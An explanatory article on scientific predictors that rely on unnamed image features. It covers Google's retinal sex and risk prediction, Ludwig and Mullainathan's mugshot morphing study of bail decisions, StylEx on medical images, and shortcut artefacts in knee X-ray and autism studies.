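# Scientific predictors that rely on features scientists cannot name

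## What it means for a model to use features nobody can name

Scientists train machine learning models called predictors to estimate a fact or outcome for a person or specimen from raw measurements, such as a photograph, the electrical trace of a heartbeat or a DNA sequence. A predictor outputs a score, and a feature is any property of the input that changes the score, whether or not anyone has a name for it. Doctors have names for many features in medical images, such as a narrowed artery, a bleed or a swollen nerve. But some predictors get the answer right using unnamed features, which experts did not know were there and cannot describe well enough for a colleague to find. Researchers disagree about what these features are.

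### The retinal photographs

The standard example is a Google study of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues) appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in February 2018. A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye. It shows the optic disc, a bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that arc out from the disc; and the macula, a darker spot that handles central vision and has the fovea at its centre.

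The training photographs came from 284,335 patients. Most were patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease, and the rest were volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The team tested its networks on 12,026 other UK Biobank volunteers and 999 other EyePACS patients. In the results below, "guessing" a quantity means giving every patient the group's average. AUC measures how well a network ranks patients, from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect ranking. The HbA1c row shows results for the EyePACS test patients, and the other rows show results for the UK Biobank test volunteers.

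| Fact predicted | From the photograph | From guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.50 |
| Age | average error 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Current smoking | AUC 0.71 | AUC 0.50 |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error 11.23 mmHg (11.35 in the detailed results) | 14.57 mmHg |
| HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar | average error 1.39 points | 1.67 points |
| Body mass index | average error 3.29 | 3.62 |
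| Major cardiac event within five years | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.50 |

Sex and age stand out, while predictions of body mass index and HbA1c were only a little better than guessing. The cardiac result needs some care, because age alone ranked the same patients at 0.66. Age, blood pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking together reached 0.72, as did SCORE, a European risk calculator. Adding the photograph's score to SCORE left it at 0.72. The margins of error are wide because only 105 of these test patients had a cardiac event, but the photograph seems to have added little information about the heart beyond what a clinic could get from a birth date, a blood pressure reading and a few questions.

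Eye doctors already knew that the retina shows signs of disease elsewhere in the body. An eye examination can reveal diabetes and some cancers, as Soglin noted in *Google AI May Reveal Health Risks Through Your Eyes* (2018). Lily Peng, one of the study's leaders, wrote in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* (2018), a post on Google's research blog, that doctors can typically tell severe high blood pressure from normal blood pressure in a retinal photograph. She presented the study's blood pressure result as an extension of what doctors could already do.

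Ophthalmologists did not expect to be able to tell a man from a woman by looking at a photograph of the retina. One of them, writing for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, recalled that when someone asked the profession whether healthy male and female retinas look different, "We all said, 'No.'" *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) described the task as "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas. There were some hints in the literature, such as the scanning studies cited in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), which suggested that retinal thickness differs between the sexes.

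Google's own team did not expect its model to predict sex either. Peng explained in *AI for Ophthalmology and the Challenges of AI in the Real World* (2023), an episode of the medical podcast NEJM AI Grand Rounds, that the project began with an intern who was learning to use the company's software. To check that the training worked, the team wanted some targets that a model should predict and some that it could not, and it chose sex as one of the impossible ones. When the intern reported that the model could predict sex, Peng thought it "must be wrong". The team rechecked the work, and the result held. Self-reported happiness, which the model could not predict, became the impossible target instead.

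### Training on labels alone

A neural network turns the pixel values of a photograph into a score through a long series of arithmetic operations. These operations use adjustable numbers, 22 million of them in the Google network, which start out random, so the first scores are useless. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in a photograph, compares the score with the known answer for that patient, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In symbols, each number *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and η sets the size of the step. A network this large can memorise its training photographs, so Poplin and colleagues ended training when performance on photographs kept out of training stopped improving. They then averaged the outputs of ten such networks.

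Nobody in this procedure marks the optic disc, measures a vessel or proposes a hypothesis. An earlier Google system that detects diabetic eye disease was trained on photographs graded by doctors, so it learned to match judgments that doctors could already make. The sex labels came with the patients' data and did not depend on what doctors could see in the photographs, so the network was not limited to features that doctors can see. Because training strengthens whatever lowers the error, the network could also use features that came from the camera rather than the retina.

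AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For a predictor that gives higher scores to men, it is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of a man scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph of a woman. An AUC of 0.97 means the predictor ranks such pairs correctly 97 times in 100.

People often misreport this AUC as being right about 97% of patients. The error appears in Managed Healthcare Executive's interview *In AI vs. Humans, AI Can ‘Surpass’ and By Far* (2025) and in the essay for the American Academy of Ophthalmology. To label a single photograph, someone has to choose a cutoff score and call everything above it male, and photographs near the cutoff can be mislabelled. The network that Korot and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.93 but labelled 86.5% of photographs correctly. Accuracy can also be higher than AUC. Fewer than 10% of Google's UK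 Biobank test patients smoked, so a program that called everyone a non-smoker would be right about 90% of the time and have an AUC of 0.5.

### What a high score leaves open

External validation means testing a trained predictor on data from institutions or populations that did not supply its training data. Google's test was weaker than this because its patients, though all new to the network, came from the same British study and American screening service as the training patients.

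For the stricter test, Korot and colleagues trained a network on UK Biobank photographs and tried it on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which were taken with a different camera model and 42.9% of which showed disease at the fovea. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Among eyes with a healthy fovea it was 85.4%, so the mix of patients seems to explain most of the drop. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained and tested networks on a mixed clinical population and reached an AUC of only 0.80 for sex. Google's 0.97 comes from one system tested on two groups of patients, and there is no reason to expect the same figure everywhere.

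A predictor can also score well by relying on a confounder, which is something associated with both the input and the outcome that can allow prediction even without the supposed link between them. Age is an obvious confounder in the cardiac result. Retinas change with age and heart attacks become more common, so a network could rank patients by cardiac risk just by estimating their age.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not the biology or behaviour under study. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists ophthalmologists' explanations for how a network could predict sex from fundus photographs. Most were anatomical, such as the distance between the optic disc and the fovea, but one was that the network had picked up traces of mascara or eyelashes, a suggestion the paper calls whimsical.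 Such traces would still work as a shortcut, because training does not exclude features that are unrelated to the retina.

The usual defence is to check how well the known factors predict the outcome on their own, as Google did with age. In the NEJM AI Grand Rounds interview, one of the hosts pointed out that this works only for confounders somebody has already thought of. Peng agreed, and said that teams working with photographs of the front of the eye routinely adjust for demographics but do not automatically adjust for eye make-up.

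### What the heat maps showed

A natural next step is to make a saliency map, or heat map, which shows which parts of the photograph most affected the prediction. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the basic method, in which a program calculates how much a small change to each pixel would change the score, then displays the most influential pixels brightest.

Poplin and colleagues used a related technique called soft attention, in which a network assigns weights to regions of the image as it makes its prediction. For each fact, they trained a smaller, less powerful network and used it only to generate maps of these weights. Their headline results came from separate networks. The supplement to the journal version, *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan et al., 2018), lists the layers of the map-generating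 network. Each map starts as a grid of 73 by 73 cells, which the network stretches over a photograph 587 pixels wide, so one cell covers roughly 8 by 8 pixels and the map is too coarse to show fine texture.

Three ophthalmologists then reviewed 100 maps for each fact, in shuffled order and without knowing what each map was meant to explain, and marked the highlighted structures. For systolic blood pressure, they marked the vessels in 98% of maps, which is reassuring because a doctor would look there too. For sex, they marked the optic disc in 78%, the vessels in 71% and "nonspecific features" in 50%. For body mass index, they marked nonspecific features in 99%.

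For sex, these maps did much less than open the "black box", though Peng wrote that they had opened it. When a map highlights the optic disc, the model could be using the disc's size, shape, colour or rim, or the vessels crossing it. Delavari and colleagues make the general point that saliency maps show where the influential regions are but do not precisely describe the features inside them.

The location of the features is also less certain than the percentages suggest. In the published version of the Google study, as Korot and colleagues quote it, the ophthalmologists "repeatedly" reported that the maps for sex highlighted the macula, but the preprint's results have no separate column for the macula. Dieck and colleagues trained another network and covered parts of 120 photographs with grey squares to see when the score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc affected the score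 in 80% of the photographs, and covering the centre of the macula affected it in about half.

### Three different kinds of ignorance

The claim that nobody can name the features behind the sex prediction could mean that experts didn't know about them, can't see them, or can't describe them.

Before the Google study, ophthalmologists did not know that a photograph of a healthy retina carried information about sex. Accurate predictions on test photographs are enough to show that it does, provided that a shortcut does not explain them. But surprise alone does not mean that the feature is hard to describe. Doctors might never have thought to compare photographs of men's and women's retinas, and might see the difference as soon as they did.

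Ophthalmologists know that photographs of the retina differ by sex, but without training they cannot see the difference. Delavari and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists, who before any training sorted the photographs by sex no better than chance and no better than non-experts. Alfredo Sadun of the Doheny Eye Institute told Managed Healthcare Executive in 2025 that he could hope for only 50% accuracy.

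Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 714 UK Biobank photographs they had set aside as ungradable, mostly because specialists could not see the main structures of the eye clearly enough. The network classified 77.0% of them correctly. Korot and colleagues suggest that it responds to faint variations in brightness that people cannot tell apart. That may be so, but a signal that remains when the anatomy is hard to see could also come from something other than anatomy.

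A feature can have a good name even if nobody can see it. No one can judge the average thickness of the macula from a photograph, but a scanner can measure it, and another laboratory would know from the name what to measure.

Experts can also know which region matters without knowing what in it matters. In the Moorfields test, accuracy was 85.4% when the fovea was healthy and 69.4% when it was diseased, and Korot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network relies on the fovea. The gap could also arise because diseased eyes look unlike the mostly healthy eyes in the training data. If the network does rely on the fovea, experts still can't tell what it uses there. The essay for the American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that ophthalmologists who know to look at the fovea still find no difference.

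### The test of a name

A feature has a name if another person, given only a description in words, can find or measure it without the model.

A name for whatever distinguishes male from female retinas must specify something people can measure. "The angle between the upper and lower veins on the nasal side of the disc" qualifies, because anyone with the photograph and a protractor can produce a number. "The fovea" does not specify what to measure, and "a more masculine-looking retina" only repeats the label. Being able to measure a feature does not show that the model uses it, or that it accounts for much of the model's accuracy. Later researchers have proposed several measurable sex differences in the retina, but Dieck and colleagues concluded that others remain unknown.

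A feature has been named only if someone else can recognize it from the description alone. The academy's essayist has a four-year-old granddaughter who can tell cats from dogs but cannot explain how. An ophthalmologist who practised on thousands of labelled photographs might learn to tell male from female retinas in the same way. That would show that people can see the difference, but it would not give a colleague a description to apply.

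The test may also work less well for some predictors. In the NEJM AI Grand Rounds interview, Peng guessed that the network combines many features, each of which slightly raises or lowers the probability. If so, every feature could pass the test on its own while the full list was far too long for anybody to use.

Researchers have drawn four conclusions from cases like this one. On the discovery view, unnamed features are biological facts that scientists have not yet put into words, but could by studying the predictor carefully. On the artefact view, they are mostly effects of how hospitals and laboratories collected the data, such as the camera, the clinic or the selection of patients. On a third view, the patterns are real and biological but have no short description, so any phrase would leave out most of the pattern. On the testing view, a predictor needs no named features if it keeps giving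 the right answers on new patients in new places.

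## The view that the features are discoveries that can be put into words

The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan make the fullest case for the discovery view in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They start by pointing out that researchers test hypotheses with data, statistics and formal models but come up with them through intuition and inspiration. This is odd, because coming up with a hypothesis also begins with data, when a researcher notices a pattern in what they have seen and remembered.

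A computer could do part of the noticing, which people do unreliably. Different people draw different conclusions from the same cases, and one person may notice different things on different days. A few cases can also be described in so many ways that some descriptions will fit by luck. Programmers build predictors to work on cases outside the training data, which weeds out many lucky fits. A predictor can also use patterns in pixels that nobody thought to look for.

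Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that an unexpected prediction is not yet a hypothesis, because people can only generalise from what they understand. Their examples include the prediction of sex from retinal photographs and an algorithm that predicts patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians can, although nobody has isolated the defects behind its predictions. Researchers who know only that one set of defendants is more likely to go to jail than another cannot generalise to other courtrooms. If they know that skin colour affects the decision, they can ask whether it also affects police officers, and whether the effect weakens at night, when skin colour is harder to see.

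### Why saliency maps do not supply a hypothesis

Suppose a saliency map for a program that tells cats from dogs highlights the whiskers. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that a reader still wouldn't know whether longer whiskers make the animal more or less cat-like. People need to know that direction to state a hypothesis. The maps can also fail to narrow anything down. When they made one for an algorithm that estimates age from a face, it highlighted almost the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age.

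There is now evidence of a worse problem, that the maps may depend very little on what the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs. For some networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it worked as a shortcut. For others, they put it on half of each, which made it useless, or left it out. The networks trained with the shortcut did use it, as their AUC fell from 0.92 on similar photographs to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

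The team then made maps with five popular methods. If the maps reflected what a network had learned, the watermark should have stood out mainly for the networks that relied on it. It stood out for all of them, with roughly twice the importance of an average part of the picture. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained at most 3%. Maps from networks trained without watermarks even gave it more importance than maps from networks that relied on it. A simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, gave similar pictures.

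Clark and colleagues tested one type of network, with each method at its default settings. They did not test soft attention, the technique used to make Google's retinal maps, so their result does not directly discredit those maps. But the optic disc and the vessels are among the most conspicuous things in a retinal photograph, and a method that tends to highlight conspicuous things would highlight them regardless of what the network had learned.

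### Predicting a judge's decision from a mugshot

Ludwig and Mullainathan built a procedure that produces a description people can test, and applied it to the decisions of American judges. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The data covered arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from 2017 to 2020. The economists trained their algorithms on 22,696 cases and report their main results on 9,604 others, in which judges jailed 23.3% of defendants. They left a further 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper, then repeated the analysis on them and got similar results.

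The first step was to predict the judge's decision. One algorithm used the current charge, prior record, age and gender, and a neural network used only the pixels of the mugshot. Together they reached an AUC of 0.780, while the mugshot alone reached 0.625. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the mugshot accounted for (0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5), or about 45%, of the predictable signal. Measured by *R*², the share of variation a statistical model accounts for, the figure was 0.03 / 0.11, or about 27%.

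These are shares of what the algorithms could predict, and most of the variation in judges' decisions was unpredictable. Even so, judges jailed the quarter of defendants whose faces the network scored as riskiest-looking 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it scored as least risky-looking. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points. The network was predicting judges' decisions, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim that a face reveals whether someone will commit a crime. They tentatively conclude that judges who respond to these facial features are making a mistake.

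The network could have been picking up only race, or something psychologists already knew about. To check, the economists paid online workers to rate the mugshots for skin tone and for four traits that earlier research had linked to how people treat a face: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. To catch anything people could sense but not describe, they also showed other workers pairs of defendants matched on gender, race and age, and paid them for guessing which one the judge had jailed. The workers were right 51.4% of the time.

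Together, these factors explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's scores, and gender alone explained 19.5%. Adding the factors to a statistical model of the judges' decisions only reduced the coefficient on the network's score from 0.70 to 0.62. So the network was using something in the face that was neither a known factor nor obvious to ordinary people.

### Morphing the faces

To find out what that was, people needed faces to compare. Ludwig and Mullainathan used counterfactual examples, which are images altered so that the predictor's score changes while everything else stays as similar as possible. Pairs of real defendants would not work, because any two real faces differ in countless ways that have nothing to do with the judge.

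They made the images with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. One turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face, and the other is trained to distinguish those pictures from real mugshots. As both improve, the pictures become realistic. Call the list of numbers *z*, the face it produces *G*(*z*), and the predicted risk of jail *m*(*G*(*z*)). In outline, a program starts with a random *z* and repeatedly replaces it with *z* + η(∂*m*/∂*z*), where η is again the size of the step. The arithmetic resembles that of training, but it changes the face rather than the predictor. Changing the pixels directly would also raise the predicted risk, but the picture would soon stop looking like a face.

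The researchers first tried this on age, where the answer is already known. Workers saw 50 pairs of faces that differed in predicted age, without being told what the difference was. They learned from feedback on each guess and picked the older face 97.8% of the time. When they were asked to describe the difference, 81.5% of their answers mentioned age or hair colour.

The next step used pairs of faces morphed to differ in predicted risk of jail. In one pair, the risk went from 13% to 41%. Fifty-four people each looked at 50 pairs, guessed which face had the higher risk, and received feedback and a small payment for each correct answer. They started out barely better than chance and reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. Then they wrote down what they thought the difference was. Common words included "shaved", "cleaner", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who did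 not know the study's findings sorted the answers into categories and found that nearly 40% of the participants had mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

A separate group of 343 workers rated more than 32,000 real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale, to test whether the difference seen in synthetic faces also matters in real ones. Defendants with higher ratings had lower predicted risk, and judges jailed them less often.

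Then the economists repeated the procedure with grooming held fixed. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same grooming score and a similar skin tone (which had turned out to correlate with grooming), trained a new predictor on the matched pairs, and made new morphs. Fifty-two people described the new differences, and about 22% of their comments were about how wide, round or full the face was. Ludwig and Mullainathan call defendants with wider, rounder or fuller faces "heavy-faced". Judges were less likely to jail them.

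| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How often people named it | nearly 40% of participants | about 22% of comments |
| Variation in the network's scores that the ratings explain | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Fall in predicted risk for a one-standard-deviation rise in the rating | 1.74 points | 2.17 points |
| Gap in actual jailing rates between the top and bottom quarters | 5.5 points | 7 points |

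Surprisingly for a court, both gaps in the last row are larger than the gap between violent and nonviolent arrests.

### How much the two names explain

The link between "heavy-faced" and the judges' decisions is the more robust finding, and barely changes after controlling for demographics, the psychological traits and people's guesses. With the same controls, the link for "well-groomed" falls by about half and is only marginally significant, perhaps because competent-looking people also tend to look well-groomed. The grooming ratings are also noisy. Two workers' ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14, so one person given the description "well-groomed" cannot measure it very well. Averaging several people's ratings reduces the noise, and each photograph in the validation set had about 11.

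The larger limitation is that about 73% of the variation in the network's scores remains unexplained. The two new features together explain 6% of the variation, and adding them to everything already known raises the total explained from 22.3% to about 27%. Part of the remainder may be noise that has nothing to do with judges. But the two ratings alone predict the judges' decisions with an AUC of 0.553, against 0.625 for the network, so they do not capture all of its useful signal. Ludwig and Mullainathan say the procedure could continue for more rounds, but they leave open how many are possible before it becomes too hard to find defendants who match on every feature named so far.

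They also asked whether people who work in the courts already knew about the features. Fifteen staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society explained how they thought judges decide. They talked about prior records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but said nothing about appearance apart from race. After looking at mugshots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

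These practitioners guessed the judges' decisions from the photographs about as accurately as the network did, but their guesses and the network's scores explained almost entirely different variation in those decisions. Each alone had an *R*² of about 0.017, and together they had 0.034, almost exactly the sum. This is a small check, with 15 people and 360 guesses, but it suggests that the network's scores did not just reflect what insiders know.

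None of this establishes that a fuller face or a tidier beard causes a judge to release someone. The economists checked some obvious alternative explanations, such as signs of drug use, mental illness or poverty, and the two features still predicted decisions. They also ran an experiment in which online workers playing the judge were more likely to jail synthetic defendants whose faces a program had randomly made less groomed or less heavy. But online workers are not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only an experiment in real courts could settle the matter. They aimed to produce hypotheses worth testing that way.

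### StylEx and the medical images

The mugshot morphs change everything that affects the score at once, so people may notice the most striking change and miss the rest. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), a Google team, used a system called StylEx to separate such changes in retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays.

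In the first of four steps, the team trained a classifier, a predictor that sorts images into groups, and checked that it worked. The paper's standard was an AUC of about 0.8, though the AUC was about 0.70 on two of the eight tasks.

Second, the team trained an image generator to copy real images while preserving the classifier's output. Training minimised *L*<sub>adv</sub> + 0.1*L*<sub>rec</sub> + 0.1*L*<sub>cls</sub>. The first term penalises unrealistic images, the second differences between the copy and the original, and the third differences between the classifier's outputs for the two. Without the third term, the generator could leave out a faint detail that the classifier depends on.

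Third, a program searched the generator for internal numbers that affected the classifier's output. The generator has 5,952 numbers that control how an image looks. The team discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make crude and unrealistic changes. The program raised and lowered each of the others in turn across 1,000 images and recorded how often this moved the classifier's probability by more than 0.15. It kept the numbers that did so often and in a consistent direction. The paper calls these attributes, and 42 remained across the eight tasks.

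Finally, a panel looked at animations in which one attribute at a time grew stronger or weaker. The panel included eye doctors or a radiologist, machine learning engineers, and researchers who study the social causes of illness. The clinicians described what they saw changing, and then the whole panel discussed why it might be useful to the classifier. The panel had time for only 15 of the 42 attributes. One expert for each kind of image chose them beforehand, favouring those that were clear and physiologically plausible, so the results don't show how often attempts at naming succeed.

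The table sorts the 15 by the panel's notes.

| Predicted fact | AUC | Already known | Probably an effect of the data | New or unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cataract (outside of eye) | 0.87 | spoke-shaped clouding of the lens; dimmer red reflection in the pupil | | |
| Low haemoglobin (outside of eye) | 0.79 | fainter vessels on the white of the eye | thicker eyeliner | |
| High HbA1c (outside of eye) | 0.70 | | thinner pale ring around the cornea | paler eyelid margin |
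| High blood pressure (retina) | 0.78 | narrowed arteries | | |
| Smoking (retina) | 0.71 | widened veins | | |
| Male sex (retina) | 0.94 | | | more visible vessels in the choroid |
| Abnormality (chest X-ray) | 0.97 | enlarged left ventricle; widened central chest or prominent aorta | darker image | |
| Black race (chest X-ray) | 0.96 | | smaller upper lungs; lower collarbones | more conspicuous bones |

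Seven of the 15 are signs that doctors already associate with the condition, which shows that the method can find a real sign without anyone specifying it in advance.

Five of the features are probably effects of how people live or how hospitals collect images. One is eyeliner, which probably helps predict low haemoglobin because the condition is common among women of reproductive age, and women are more likely to wear eye make-up. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female. Peng was right to warn that teams do not automatically adjust for eye make-up.

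The pale ring took more detective work. It becomes more common with age, and so does high blood sugar, yet a thicker ring went with a *lower* predicted chance of high HbA1c. People who knew the dataset worked out why. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain are unusually healthy. As for the dark X-rays, the panel suspected portable machines, which hospitals use at the bedsides of sicker patients and which give more variable exposures. (The paper's abstract describes these images as underexposed, but the detailed results describe them as overexposed.)

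The remaining three attributes may be discoveries. A paler eyelid margin may be a sign of disease in the eyelid's oil glands, which is more common in people with diabetes. More conspicuous bones may reflect denser bone, and earlier studies have reported differences in average bone density between racial groups. The panel stressed that race is a social category and that environment or nutrition could produce such differences, so it would not call the bone difference biological.

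The third concerns the retinal sex prediction. When Lang and colleagues made the vessels of the choroid, a layer behind the retina, more visible, the classifier's score moved towards male. This passes one part of the test of a name, since another eye doctor would know where to look. But earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the panel wondered whether the men and women in UK Biobank differ in short-sightedness or in the pigment at the back of the eye. Elsewhere the paper treats the same finding as further evidence of known sex differences in the choroid, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's caution. The panel also examined only one of the six attributes that survived for sex. So StylEx produced a candidate name for part of the signal in the retina, and later studies would have to measure the named feature in real photographs.

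Researchers have found a marker of sudden cardiac death by a similar method, and others have used counterfactual images to check products for faults. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), had dermatologists examine altered images for five classifiers that look for melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifiers relied partly on pigment patterns that dermatologists also use, and partly on features they should have ignored, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance.

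### Can the pictures mislead?

A sceptic can object that the generator's pictures might show differences the predictor does not use. If scruffy people in the mugshots also tend to have another feature that affects the score, the generator may change both, and people will name the scruffiness even though the predictor uses only the other feature.

Ludwig and Mullainathan answer with their test on real photographs. They argue that if the participants had been wrong about grooming, independent ratings of it would have been unrelated to the network's scores, but the two were related. This rules out a difference that exists only in the synthetic faces. It does not rule out another feature that correlates with grooming. If the network really used beard length, for example, grooming would still correlate with its scores. This is plausible because participants wrote down "shaved", "shorter" and "moustache",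 which are all about facial hair. Rating beards separately could test it.

StylEx has a different safeguard. The program changes one internal number at a time and measures how the classifier's score responds, so the resulting change in the image certainly moved the score. But one number can alter several things in a picture, and it is uncertain which of them was responsible. Measuring the named feature in real images would help here too.

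Morphing can also miss features. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it can only show those the generator can draw. This matters for faint signals such as the sex difference in the retina, and it is why Lang and colleagues trained their generator together with the classifier's output.

### Do people name only what they have words for?

The other objection is that people shown an ambiguous pair of images may reach for a familiar word, much as people see butterflies in ink blots. Because of this concern, Ludwig and Mullainathan did not interpret the morphs themselves. If two experienced researchers had come up with a good idea while looking at the morphs, nobody could have said whether it came from the morphs or from the researchers. They rely instead on agreement among strangers, who tended to name the same feature even though they had seen mostly different pairs.

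Agreement shows that people saw something in common, but it doesn't help with a feature nobody has a word for. The economists concede that their procedure cannot produce a wholly new concept, and they give gravity and probability as examples of breakthroughs it could not have produced. Lang and colleagues report a milder form of this problem. In some of their animations, the experts could see the image changing but could not clearly describe or explain the change.

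The evidence for the discovery view is good but limited. People who had never heard of "heavy-faced" as a factor in court decisions found it by looking at altered pictures, and it held up in real cases. But a method that depends on existing words will find features that those words fit, so its successes are weak evidence about the 73% of the network's variation that nobody has named.

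## The view that the features are artefacts of how the data were collected

The StylEx panel attributed five of the 15 image features it examined to the data. Experts had picked the 15 partly because they looked physiologically plausible, so artefacts may be more common among the features the panel did not examine, as people who hold the artefact view would expect.

People who hold this view argue that training strengthens any pattern that lowers the error, whether it comes from a disease or from a machine. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* credits Geirhos and colleagues with the formal account of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on benchmark data but fails when conditions change.

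Many such rules come from hospitals. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, points out that hospitals, and wards within a hospital, differ in how their images look and how sick their patients are. A network can use even the marker for the patient's left side as a clue to the ward, and the ward as a clue to the outcome. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for detecting shortcuts, cites networks that identified collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them, and a case in which the identity of the scanner perfectly predicted hip fracture labels. Tumour slides also contain features that identify the hospital they came from.

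A mark can help a predictor even if it appears on only some of the images. Suppose it appears on a share *p* of images from sick patients and a share *q* of images from everyone else. If the predictor scores every marked image above every unmarked one and ties the rest, then in a random pair with one image from each group, the sick patient's image scores higher with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and lower with probability *q*(1 − *p*). Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.5 + (*p* − *q*)/2. A mark on 60% of one group and 40% of the other gives an AUC of 0.6, and several weak marks together can give a much higher one.

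Networks can learn shortcuts for familiar diseases too, but when a network predicts pneumonia, a radiologist can look at the lungs and disagree. If a network predicts something that radiologists cannot see, they cannot confirm or overrule the prediction by looking at the scan. The evidence then has to come from how researchers collected and tested the data.

### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

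Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, at the American health system Dartmouth Health, set out to show how easily this goes wrong. They took knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and trained a standard image network to predict things that a knee X-ray should not show. The two main examples, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, were whether patients abstained from beer and whether they abstained from refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans.

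The beer result is slightly better than two of Google's results from retinal photographs, which had AUCs of 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for a major cardiac event. An AUC of about 0.7 on patients from the same study is therefore weak evidence of a biological link. This doesn't make the retinal results false, and smoking and heart disease are much more likely to affect the retina than beer is to affect a knee X-ray.

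The Dartmouth team traced the predictions partly to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers that identified the clinic. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper from the same group, reports that a network could identify the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken with over 95% accuracy, and that the centres differed in their patients' demographics and outcomes. If the centres also differed in what their patients ate and drank, recognising the centre would help a network predict who ate beans.

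Removing the effect of the machine's manufacturer or the clinic did not help much, because the networks then learned other patterns. Hill told Dartmouth Health that a network prevented from learning one such pattern will learn another it had not used before. So if a team removes one known shortcut and the score stays high, it cannot conclude that the remaining signal is biological.

Health Imaging goes a little too far in reporting that the X-rays contained nothing that could reliably guide the predictions. Knees differ in size between men and women, and between heavier and lighter people, and these groups may differ in how much beer they drink. Some of the 0.73 could therefore come from real anatomy. These anatomical differences would not be signs of beer drinking, but standardising the X-ray machines would not remove them. The artefact view covers errors that come from who ends up in each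 group as well as errors that come from equipment.

The team also found that a network could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. This is a problem for any study whose X-rays of sick and healthy patients were taken at different times.

### A perfect score for autism

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, reported that networks could distinguish autistic children from other children using photographs of the retina. The study had 958 participants under 19 at Severance Hospital in Seoul. Half were autistic, and the other half matched them in age and sex. The networks classified every test photograph correctly, with an AUC of 1.00. They did equally well even with four-year-olds.

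This result is remarkable because doctors diagnose autism from behaviour. For comparison, the paper cites a standard questionnaire for toddlers, which correctly identifies 83% of autistic children and 94% of those without autism.

Another possible explanation is how the photographs were collected, which the paper describes in its methods section. The psychiatry department recruited the autistic children between April and October 2022, while the comparison photographs came from the eye department's archive and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Over 15 years a hospital may replace its cameras, change their settings or save its files differently, and any of these changes could distinguish most of the archive from pictures taken during seven months of 2022. The two groups also came to the hospital for different reasons, since the comparison children had presumably come about their eyes.

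The two sets differed visibly in at least one way, since most of the comparison photographs had panels at the edge showing the patient's age, sex and examination date. Kim and colleagues noticed this and cropped 10% from the top and bottom of every picture. Cropping was sensible, but it could not remove a difference in colour, sharpness or file compression that affects the whole photograph.

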